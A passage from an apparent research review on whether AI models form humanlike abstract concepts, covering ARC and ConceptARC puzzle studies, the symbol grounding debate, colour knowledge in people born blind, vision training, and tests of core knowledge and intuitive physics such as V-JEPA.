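The most direct evidence of Potemkin understanding is that models contradicted their own programs. The team looked at cases where a model's program solved all of a puzzle's original examples and its test, and compared the program with the model's answers in classification, generation and inversion. By the team's counts, about 8 percent of all these answers, right and wrong, contradicted the program on the public puzzles, and about 24 percent did on the new ones. Only 21 percent of the wrong answers agreed with the program, but this figure is less useful because a correct program should disagree with nearly every wrong answer.

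Even these contradictions may not mean what they would in a person, who would normally remember the rule. The model handled each use in a separate conversation, so it could not see its earlier program and had to infer the rule again. The ConceptARC models often changed their type of rule between runs, so some of the contradictions may come from the model finding the right rule the first time and a different one the second time.

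The team also held the models back by mostly using low reasoning effort to save money. Claude's score on all five uses fell from 38 to 22 percent when it had no thinking budget, so a larger budget might well have raised the other scores. The study also lacks a proper human baseline. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author solved it, usually out of two or three who tried, and no group of ordinary people has attempted the five uses. People in the CogARC study failed about a quarter of first attempts on the median puzzle, so their scores would presumably drop a good deal over five uses too.

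### Similar operations, similar internal states

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about what models abstract. The team, which includes Beger and Yi, wrote a program that builds puzzles from a layout, which determines what is in the grid; a selector, which picks the objects the rule applies to; and an action, which changes those objects. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, and annotators checked that the examples were enough to determine the rule.

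The team tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. It scored highest on "center", at 83 percent, and lowest on "count", at 33 percent. It scored 36 percent on "same and different". The "count" puzzles show the count as stripes painted over the grid, which may have made them harder for the model.

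Requiring ten correct grids raises the same problem as requiring five uses. A solver that has the right rule but gets one grid in ten wrong on average would complete all ten only 35 percent of the time. Partly correct rules would produce similar results, and they probably explain some of the failures. The team also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. It completed all ten test grids in 2 percent of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58 percent when given 24. At least for that network, three examples were often too few to learn the exact rule.

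In the more novel part of the study, the team recorded a model's internal state, the list of numbers it holds at the end of the third example, when it has seen enough to infer the rule but has not yet seen a test grid. They then measured how often a puzzle's list was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of a puzzle with a different action. Chance would give 50 percent. In the later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure reached 73 percent for actions, compared with 65 percent for ConceptARC's concepts and 58 percent for selectors at the same layer. When the team compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for actions fell by less than two percentage points.

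Puzzles that involve moving objects tend to produce similar internal states in the network, even when their grids look quite different and their full rules differ. Mondorf and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models form stable abstractions of operations such as moving, removing and recolouring. They note that the evidence is only correlational, because they have not altered these internal states to see whether the model's answers change.

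This can be reconciled with the unintended rules. In the puzzle about top and bottom shapes, Gemini was right to remove two shapes but chose the wrong two. In the puzzle generator's terms, it had the right action but the wrong selector. Selectors are what the network's states separated least clearly, and concepts such as "above and below" and "inside and outside" are mostly used in the selector. Perhaps these models have firm concepts of what to do to an object but shakier ones of which object to do it to. However, Qwen3.5-27B scored 66 percent on the concepts that mainly concern selection and 61 percent on those that mainly concern actions, which counts against this idea.

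### Whether people make the same mistakes

People, too, often pick the right operation but get a detail wrong, such as which object to change or which colour to use. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers from more than 1,700 people and two open-weight reasoning models. They asked a language model to suggest small edits to a program for the intended rule, and kept an edited program only if it produced the exact wrong grid that a person or model had given. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers, human and machine.

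In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, a rule that fits the first two examples but fails on the third. Among the human errors that the method could explain, the most common type, at 45 percent, was using the right operation with the wrong feature or value. This was also the models' most common error, at 64 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. Both people and models also tended to settle on rules that were simpler than the intended one or fit only some of the examples.

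LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the edits involved. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored around 0.7 for weaker configurations and about 0.6 for the models that were more accurate than people. The lower score was not reliably better than chance.

This makes the models look much more human than the ConceptARC results do, but the method starts from the intended rule and allows only a few changes. It will therefore tend to miss rules with a quite different structure, such as Gemini's sorting by size and colour number. Errors from such rules are probably among the half that the method could not explain. The result shows that people and models make similar mistakes when they are already close to the intended rule.

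People and models also find different puzzles hard. The correlation between human and model success rates across puzzles was only about 0.3, while the model configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. The same difference appears on ConceptARC. With text and Python, o3 scored 80 percent on "count" and people scored 61, but on "clean up", where the solver removes stray cells from a pattern, o3 scored 47 percent and people scored 89.

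### The newest models

The newest commercial models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which all predate GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have repeated the work on models from late 2026.

The newer models' scores put a rough limit on how often they could be using unintended rules. On ConceptARC, o3's unintended rules gave the wrong answer about 45 percent of the time. If such rules failed equally often on ARC-AGI-1, a model that scores 98.5 percent there could be using them on at most about 3 percent of the puzzles, because otherwise it would make more mistakes than it does. This estimate is loose because the puzzles are different, ARC Prize counts a puzzle as solved if either of two answers is correct, and a better model may be better at choosing shortcuts that happen to work.

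The limit also applies only to rules that sometimes give the wrong answer. Gemini's test for "outside", which follows empty cells to the edge of the grid, could be right every time, so researchers couldn't tell from even a perfect score whether a model was using the concept of a container or of connected cells. To find out, they would have to ask the new models for their rules and give people the same puzzles written as digits.

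## Do abstract concepts need grounding in perception and action?

Many researchers think that a concept needs grounding, a connection to what it refers to, and that people get this connection from perception and action. For example, a person who sees the frame in an ARC puzzle as a container has been putting things into cups and boxes since infancy, whereas a model trained only on text has learned about containers only from text.

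### The argument for grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023), this learner could find out which characters follow which but never what any of them stands for. Harnad thought that a program that manipulates symbols by rules is in the same position. Its output means something to a person who reads Chinese, but *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad as calling such meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

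A dictionary is useful only to someone who already knows some of the words. According to *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), people almost certainly know their first words because they can pick out the things those words refer to. So not every concept needs its own link to the senses. A reader can learn what a bridge loan is from a definition, as long as the chain of definitions ends in words the reader can apply to things.

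In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou made the stronger claim that a concept is a partial re-run of perceptual experience, so thinking about a bridge reactivates some of the brain activity from when the person saw and crossed bridges. Rival theories, in which the mind works with arbitrary symbols, have to explain how experience turns into those symbols, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls Barsalou's transduction problem. Brain studies offer Barsalou's theory some support, since words for actions engage areas that control movement, but that activity could be a by-product of understanding the words.

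Abstract concepts such as justice are the hard case for grounding because people can't perceive them directly. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract matters through metaphors drawn from bodily experience. In their account, people say prices "rise" because a pile gets higher as someone adds to it, and they describe a person as "in" trouble or "out of" danger as if trouble and danger were containers. If Lakoff and Johnson are right, a system without a body lacks the experience that people use to form abstract concepts.

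Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies well enough to cut the cable and answer in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar conversations. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail here because the task requires connecting words to real things.

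They put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Its text-only successors soon gave sensible advice on such questions, so the bear example failed as a prediction about behaviour. The argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and the leading models of 2026 are trained on images and by reinforcement learning as well.

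### Meaning and abstraction

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey with them. On that definition, a system could give perfect advice about bears without having learned the meaning of any word. So their argument about meaning doesn't show that good abstraction requires grounding.

A message about a coconut doesn't contain the coconut, but a message that includes an ARC grid contains the frame and dots that the puzzle is about. The octopus could therefore test a rule about "inside" against the examples without leaving the water. So the octopus argument gives no reason to expect text-trained models to fail at ARC, and their success at ARC doesn't refute it. A link to the world also doesn't guarantee abstraction. The computer-vision system that labelled photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge had a link to real bridges, but it could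 not have extended the concept of a bridge to a loan.

Some researchers also reject the claim that meaning requires grounding. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that concepts get their meaning from their role among other concepts. On this view, someone understands "loan" by knowing how it relates to lenders, debts, interest and due dates, and a language model can learn those relations from text. This seems convincing for loans but less so for "left" and "right", because the same relations can fit the world in more than one way. Left is the opposite of right, but that would still be true if the two words swapped meanings.

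A few examples might be enough to show a model which word refers to which thing. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this idea with directions and colours. They showed language models what "left" meant in a small grid world, then tested them on related words such as "right". The largest model learned the words it was taught and also got several untaught ones correct. They suggest that text may supply most of the structure of a domain, so a model needs only a little grounding to connect that structure to the world. However, the grid world was written as text, so the model had connected words to a diagram and not to its surroundings. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) applies a similar idea to objects in a simulated 3D world. The objects' behaviour in a stacking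 task helps to ground words, and learning "sphere" can help with "round".

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that meaning requires grounding but not senses. Harnad's question applies equally to the vectors, or lists of numbers, inside a neural network, so they call their version the vector grounding problem. They list five relations that researchers have called grounding, which connect a representation to what it is about (referential), to perception and movement (sensorimotor), to other representations (relational), to other speakers (communicative) and to stored knowledge (epistemic). They argue that only referential grounding matters for Harnad's problem, and that this kind of grounding depends on a system's causal history.

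A model's internal states could come to be about bridges, and not only about the word "bridge", in roughly this way. People write about bridges because there are bridges, so the text carries information about them. Developers then train the model on human judgments of its answers, and people tend to prefer true answers. This training favours internal states that help the model get the facts about bridges right, which would make those states about bridges.

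On this account, cameras do not guarantee grounding either, because a model that learns to match pictures with captions is still learning which patterns occur together. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following a rule book. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recalls the objection that adding cameras and microphones to the room would supply "just more Chinese".

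*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of referential grounding, since Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that it doesn't show that a model understands anything. This objection has force for abstraction, because a model's internal state can refer to bridges without helping the model notice that a plank over a ditch is one.

### What people born blind know about colour

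If concepts re-run perceptual experience, people born blind should have a poor grasp of colour. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Half of the 60 objects, such as a fairy tale book, work better when they are colourful, while the rest, such as an instructional manual, do not.

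The answers of individual blind people correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave objects like the fairy tale book more colours, by about the same margin. The blind participants could not have remembered what the objects looked like, and probably nobody had told them how many colours each one has. They seem to have reasoned from what each object is for. One explained that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". Earlier studies reviewed by Hauptman and colleagues found that blind people also know which colours resemble each other, and that two strawberries are more likely to share a colour than two cars.

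This is strong evidence that some concepts don't require experience in the matching sense. But blind people still touch, hear and move through the world, and may understand colour by building on concepts they acquired that way, so it isn't evidence that a mind can do without senses altogether.

A language model is a more extreme case than a blind person. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the differences within pairs of similarly shaped objects, GPT-4 agreed with the blind group (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group (0.23). Language evidently contains much information about appearance. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, that much smaller text-only models partly recovered how similar people perceive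 colours to be.

### Comparing the concepts of models and people

In a much broader comparison, Xu, Peng and colleagues had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions and compared the results with existing ratings from thousands of people (*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, 2025). Some dimensions, such as how exciting a word is, have no direct link to a sense. Others concern a particular sense or part of the body, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their legs.

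They then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows in how many cases they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Type of dimension | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues describe as trained on images as well as text, succeeded on sensory and motor dimensions. Its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was largest on the dimensions most closely related to vision. How closely a dimension was related to vision explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 percent of the variation in improvement from Google's text-only PaLM to its successor, Gemini. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues,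 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the correlation with people on the visual dimension rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4.

The pattern is consistent with images having helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of them undisclosed. The two studies also disagree about how GPT-4 was trained. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text. If they are wrong, their result is weaker evidence of what language alone can teach. If the version that Xu and colleagues used was also trained only on text, images cannot explain its better ratings.

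A model can also learn to give humanlike ratings without any new sensory input. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. The model's ratings on the visual dimension had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so training on images had not been enough. Further training on human ratings of English words raised the similarity between the model's arrangement of concepts and people's from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. Training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form hardly improved the ratings, which suggests that part of what the model learned was how people use a rating scale. Ratings are therefore weak evidence for or against grounding.

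A better test is what comes to mind unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations for each. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Another model sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, emotions and other internal states, social content, and word associations. Across the nouns, no model's mix of categories correlated with people's above 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models produced more word associations and fewer emotions than people did.

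The gap was much smaller when the same models rated words on named dimensions. The best model reached 0.76, compared with 0.87 for people. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't draw on it as people do. Similarly, models tested on ConceptARC could often find the intended rule but did not strongly favor it. Lack of a body may explain part of the gap, but some of it comes from the training that turns a model into an assistant, since models not yet trained to follow instructions came somewhat closer to people.

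GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had correlations of only 0.26 to 0.30 with people in this study, yet the same three models solved most of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that Beger, Yi and Mitchell gave them. Solving those puzzles therefore does not require a humanlike way of grounding abstract words.

### Does seeing help with problems in words?

If grounding improves abstraction, a model trained on images should reason better even about problems that contain no images. Researchers can test this by comparing a model with a version of it that has also had visual training.

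Most results on spatial problems slightly favour models trained on images. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) describes scenes in words and reports scores of 42.1 percent for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and 37.9 percent for the text model Qwen3-8B. A larger pair from the same family scored 45.5 and 42.6 percent, respectively. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found a similar advantage when models had to track a turning viewpoint from a description. But *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), whose text grids are closer to ARC, found no clear relation between visual training and performance.

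Better spatial reasoning did not bring more humanlike concepts. Chlapanis and colleagues tested the same 8B pair and found that the properties and ratings given by the version with vision were less like people's (0.52 against 0.70 for the ratings). The companies may also have changed the text and the later training between the versions in these pairs, so vision may not explain either the gain or the loss.

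*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) avoids this problem by training small models from scratch on an artificial task that requires binding, or tracking which property belongs to which object. Models also trained on meaningful images could handle sequences longer than any in training, while the performance of text-only models and models given noise dropped sharply. This is the best evidence here that training on images can lead a network to learn a more general rule. But the task is very simple, and nobody knows whether the effect would persist in a model trained on most of the internet.

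Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked inside larger models. They averaged a model's internal representations of text and of images, giving μ_text and μ_visual, and took the direction between them:

v = (μ_text − μ_visual) / ‖μ_text − μ_visual‖.

Then, while the model answered questions that contained only text, they removed the part of each internal state h that lies along v:

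h ← h − (h·v)v.

Removing this direction from Chameleon-7B lowered its accuracy on a task about following directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions by 5.6 points. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered accuracy on the first task by only 2 points. So Chameleon relied on something it had learned from images, even though the task included no images.

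A model can rely on visual training without benefiting from it, because a model without that training might solve the same problems another way. Qwen2.5-7B, which its developers describe as trained only on text, already had a similar structure. When the visual direction found in its sister model was removed from Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on logic. It had apparently learned from text some of what Chameleon learned from pictures.

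*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that using images together with text raised scores by an average of 4.3 percent on several abstract reasoning tests, including ARC. The images help with the overall layout and the text with exact cells. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025), Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues found a larger difference between a model that generates video and a language model of similar size. They froze both networks and trained only small add-on modules. The video model received each puzzle example as a short film that begins with the input grid and ends with the output, and the language model received it as text. The video model solved 16.75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and the language model 8 percent. The video model also needed far fewer examples to learn mazes, though the language model was better at chess, probably because people write so much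 about chess.

Both scores are far below those of the leading models, so the result matters mainly as evidence about learning from few examples. Even there, the video model may have done better because of an easier input format rather than better concepts. Its input shows which cells lie above one another, while the language model has to work this out from a row of characters.

### Telling better abstraction from better perception

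The format problem affects most tests on ARC, as the low ConceptARC scores on image input showed. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) found that three leading models located filled squares in a picture far less accurately than text symbols in the same positions. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) shows one way to separate reasoning from perception, which is to give models the same problem as a diagram and as a description with identical information. A gain on the description then cannot come from better perception. For models already well trained in textual reasoning, further training on images and text mainly improved perception.

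A convincing experiment would combine this with the controls of *Seeing to Generalize*. Researchers would train several copies of one network on the same text. One copy would also get video, or a robot's camera and movement records. Another would get the same recordings scrambled, and a third would get more text instead. Researchers would then test every copy on problems stated only in words, including some about debts, promises or timetables, where picturing the scene is no obvious help. Lakoff and Johnson's theory predicts that the copy with real recordings would do better on these too, or would need fewer examples, because people think about such things in terms of paths, heights and containers. If that copy did better only on spatial problems such as mazes and rotations, sensory experience would have improved little beyond its spatial concepts.

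The researchers could also ask each copy to state its rules, as Beger and colleagues did, and count how often it described "inside" in terms of a container. They could repeat Zhang and colleagues' intervention on problems that are not about space. If removing the visual direction made a model worse at following spatial directions but did not affect its ability to work out when a bridge loan should fall due, its concept of a loan would depend little on that part of what it had learned from looking at bridges.

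## Does a reasoner need core knowledge of objects, number, space and agents?

According to core knowledge theory, infants can understand very early that a ball that rolls behind a sofa and comes out at the other end is the same ball and existed all along, because the human mind has specialised systems for basic features of the world. Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler described four main systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space, and considered a fifth for social life. Later work extended the list to six, as Favole, Squillero and colleagues recount in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026).

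### The drawbridge experiment

Infants cannot explain what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In one event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the other, it swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been.

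The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown tired of its movement. They showed no such preference when the box stood beside the screen, where it did not block the full swing, so the full swing alone did not attract them. They apparently knew that the hidden box was still there and that solid objects cannot pass through each other.

A five-month-old has had time to learn a lot by watching, however, so the experiment does not show that this knowledge is innate. Animals can provide better evidence, because researchers can control what a chick sees from the moment it hatches. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, cite signs of similar knowledge in chicks, crows and their relatives, primates and marine mammals.

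### From infants to coloured grids

Chollet took four kinds of knowledge from this theory when he designed ARC. A solver needs to see that neighbouring cells of one colour can form an object, that an object can continue behind another, and that objects affect each other on contact, as when a shape slides until it hits a wall. It needs small numbers to count shapes or find the most common colour. It also needs some geometry and topology to recognise symmetry and rotation and to tell whether a dot lies inside a frame. The fourth kind concerns goals. A person may see a static input grid and its output as the beginning and end of a deliberate action, such as a line steering around obstacles to reach a target.

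A solver with a concept of objects still needs a way to divide the grid into them. Two green squares that touch only at a corner are one object if diagonal contact counts and two if it doesn't. Favole and colleagues' hand-coded solver therefore searches for a way to divide the grid and for the rule at the same time.

The grid puzzles hardly involve agents. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasoning in them into six types: objects, geometry, spatial relations, numbers, completing patterns, and combinations of several steps. None of these requires a solver to work out what somebody wants or believes. A perfect score on the puzzles is therefore poor evidence about whether a reasoner needs knowledge of agents.

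The claim that reasoning requires core knowledge can mean that the knowledge is innate, that it has to come before other learning because everything else builds on it, or only that a reasoner must have it by the time it starts on a problem, whatever the source. Chollet's call to hard-code core knowledge rests on the idea that people are born with it, while Lake and colleagues asked only that a machine have it before starting on the problem. If a machine learned about hidden objects from video, that would refute the idea that developers have to build in this knowledge, but it would not show how infants come to have it.

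### Testing models on what young children know

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have core knowledge at all. They wrote 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities, and gave them to 230 models with 11 different prompts. For example, they tested object permanence with a video in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to find the ball.

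Following the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, they treat nine of the abilities as low-level, because children acquire them earlier. The three high-level ones are understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and using tools. These are some of the scores for people and for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | Level | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Low | 88% | 53% | 57% |
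| Seeing what others see | Low | 92% | 43% | 55% |
| Intuitive physics | Low | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | Low | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| Understanding intentions | High | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Using tools | High | 92% | 97% | 98% |

The best model, o1, answered 75 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with 87 percent for people. Accuracy rose significantly less with model size on seven of the nine low-level abilities than on the high-level ones. Larger models did worse than smaller ones at working out what others see. Models trained to reason did no better overall than similar models without that training.

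Li and colleagues did raise accuracy by more than 6 percent with one prompt, which added a short description of the concept behind the question. So the models probably contained some of the knowledge but failed to apply it without the description.

The results fit Piaget's stages better than Spelke's theory. Spelke counts understanding agents and their goals as core knowledge, yet both models in the table beat people on intentions. The 12 abilities don't include number, another of Spelke's systems. The evidence for a deficit is therefore strongest for hidden objects, physical events and other people's viewpoints. Some open models also have nearly the opposite profile. QVQ-72B-Preview scored 83 percent on seeing what others see and 31 percent on intentions. That looks more like a difference in training than the lack of one common foundation.

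Li and colleagues suggest teaching models core knowledge before the main training, so that later learning can build on it. Their results make it doubtful that core knowledge has to come first. If o1 really understands tools and intentions but not hidden objects, a machine can learn these things in a different order from a child. But o1 may instead be answering the high-level questions through shortcuts, in which case we can't tell from its scores what it learned or in what order.

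### Changing the picture so that the answer flips

Li and colleagues tested for shortcuts with a method they call concept hacking. They altered the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the same question had the opposite answer. For example, in an ordinary photograph of a long bridge, the far end looks narrower even though the bridge has the same width throughout. The altered version would have to show a bridge that really does narrow.

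A model that answers both correctly appears to understand how distance affects appearance. A model that is right only about the ordinary bridge may simply have learned that bridges have parallel sides. Being right only about the altered bridge is not evidence of this understanding, because a model that always trusted appearances would also get that one right.

Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on the two. Larger models were not reliably closer to human performance. GPT-4o was among the models that did well on the ordinary pictures and worse than chance on the altered ones. Random guessing would have scored around chance, so GPT-4o must have been giving the usual answer whatever the picture showed. This may be a shortcut, but poor visual perception could have the same effect, since a model that cannot detect the alteration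 can only rely on what bridges are usually like.

The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would reason about hidden objects. The method would work just as well on these newer models.

### The case against building it in

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of programming their own understanding of a subject into a system, which helps for a while and then holds it back. As computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, namely search and learning, overtake the hand-coded ones. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that researchers should stop trying to capture in simple form such things as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries,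 a list similar to Spelke's.

ARC's history fits Sutton's argument well, since language models have far outscored the program of hand-written grid operations that won the 2020 contest. But his argument is about which methods work best when computing is plentiful, not whether a learner with only a child's experience could do without built-in knowledge.

### Learning about hidden objects from video

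Garrido and colleagues looked for knowledge of objects in V-JEPA, a network from Meta trained on videos with parts missing. V-JEPA predicts a list of numbers that summarises the missing part. Predicting the pixels themselves would mean guessing at details nobody could predict, such as the flicker of every leaf on a tree.

Call the visible part of a video x and the hidden part y. An encoder f turns x into numbers, and a second network p, the predictor, uses these to guess the numbers for y. The target comes from f̄, a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Training minimises

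‖p(f(x)) − f̄(y)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the guess and the target. After each step, the copy's weights move slightly towards those of f. The copy is there because a single network producing both the guess and the target could easily cheat, by turning every video into the same numbers. Since the encoder does best when its summaries are predictable, it tends to keep what matters for the future, such as where a ball is going, and to drop the flicker.

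The researchers can measure V-JEPA's surprise without retraining it. They give it the first frames of a video, have it predict the next ones, and measure its prediction error with the same formula used in training. They repeat this throughout the video. Given two videos that differ only in one event, such as whether a ball reappears from behind a screen, they treat the video with the higher average surprise as V-JEPA's choice of the impossible one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

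On IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA chose correctly 98 percent of the time. It scored 66 percent on a second test, GRASP, and 62 percent on a third, InfLevel. A network that predicts pixels did little better than an untrained one, as did two models that answer in words, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results by type of event come from a smaller V-JEPA that had learned only from instructional videos:

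| Type of event | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object needs support | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Hidden objects still exist | GRASP | 71% | 54% |
| Moving objects keep moving | GRASP | 62% | 54% |
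| Solid objects block each other | GRASP, InfLevel | no reliable gain | |
| Objects collide | GRASP | no reliable gain | |
| Objects keep their colour | GRASP | no reliable gain | |
| Unsupported objects fall | InfLevel | no reliable gain | |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used whichever length of preceding video gave the best score for each type of event. But the gap between the trained and untrained networks is still large. V-JEPA evidently learned from video that hidden objects usually reappear, though nobody had built in the idea of an object. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without hard-wired core knowledge.

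Two of V-JEPA's failures, on solid objects and on collisions, involve one object acting on another. The five-month-olds in the drawbridge experiment did notice when one solid object seemed to pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA may fail because such interactions are too rare in its training videos, because its memory of three or four seconds is too short, or because a learner has to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

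### Harder videos

In the same year, some of the same researchers released a more demanding test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and not pass through each other. The scenes are more realistic, with changing shadows and lighting and, in some videos, a moving camera. Most models scored at chance.

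According to Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, people scored 96 percent on this test, while V-JEPA 2, a successor trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52 percent. Two smaller versions, one of them trained on video from cameras worn by children, scored 50 and 54 percent.

The way researchers measure surprise may be part of the problem. Su and colleagues plotted it frame by frame and found almost the same curve for the possible and impossible versions of a scene, so a little noise could change which version had the higher average. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) argues that an average over a whole scene cannot show whether a model reacted to the vanished ball or to something else in view. It notes that infant research has a similar problem. Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson tracked infants' pupils from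 moment to moment in a test of object permanence and saw changes that an average would have hidden.

A poor measure is only part of the explanation, though. Instead of measuring surprise, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) trains a simple classifier directly on V-JEPA 2's internal numbers. The classifier told possible from impossible events about 58 percent of the time, only a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The same kind of classifier did worse when it used a pixel-predicting network or basic statistics of colour and motion. A classifier could identify a clip's visual style, out of four options, about 98 percent of the time. These results show no firm grasp of what objects can do, though V-JEPA 2 may have one that a simple classifier cannot find.

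All these videos are silent. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) adds a test, IntPhys-X, in which a model can spot the impossible event only by combining the video with its sound.

V-JEPA's 98 percent score on IntPhys still counts against the view that developers must build in object permanence, since the model learned at least a simple form of it. But people notice when a ball vanishes whether or not the camera is moving, while V-JEPA's ability to do so seems to depend on the camera. An abstract concept of a ball should leave out details such as lighting, and V-JEPA's knowledge of objects seems too dependent on how a scene looks. It is far from the object concept that people apply to coloured cells on a grid.

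A system called ADEPT takes the opposite approach. It starts with rough representations of objects and simulates how they will move, and researchers have compared its measure of surprise with human judgments. Running ADEPT and V-JEPA on the same realistic videos would be a good way to test whether built-in objects help. But ADEPT would first have to find the objects in cluttered video, which may be the hardest part.

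### Adding visual priors to an ARC solver

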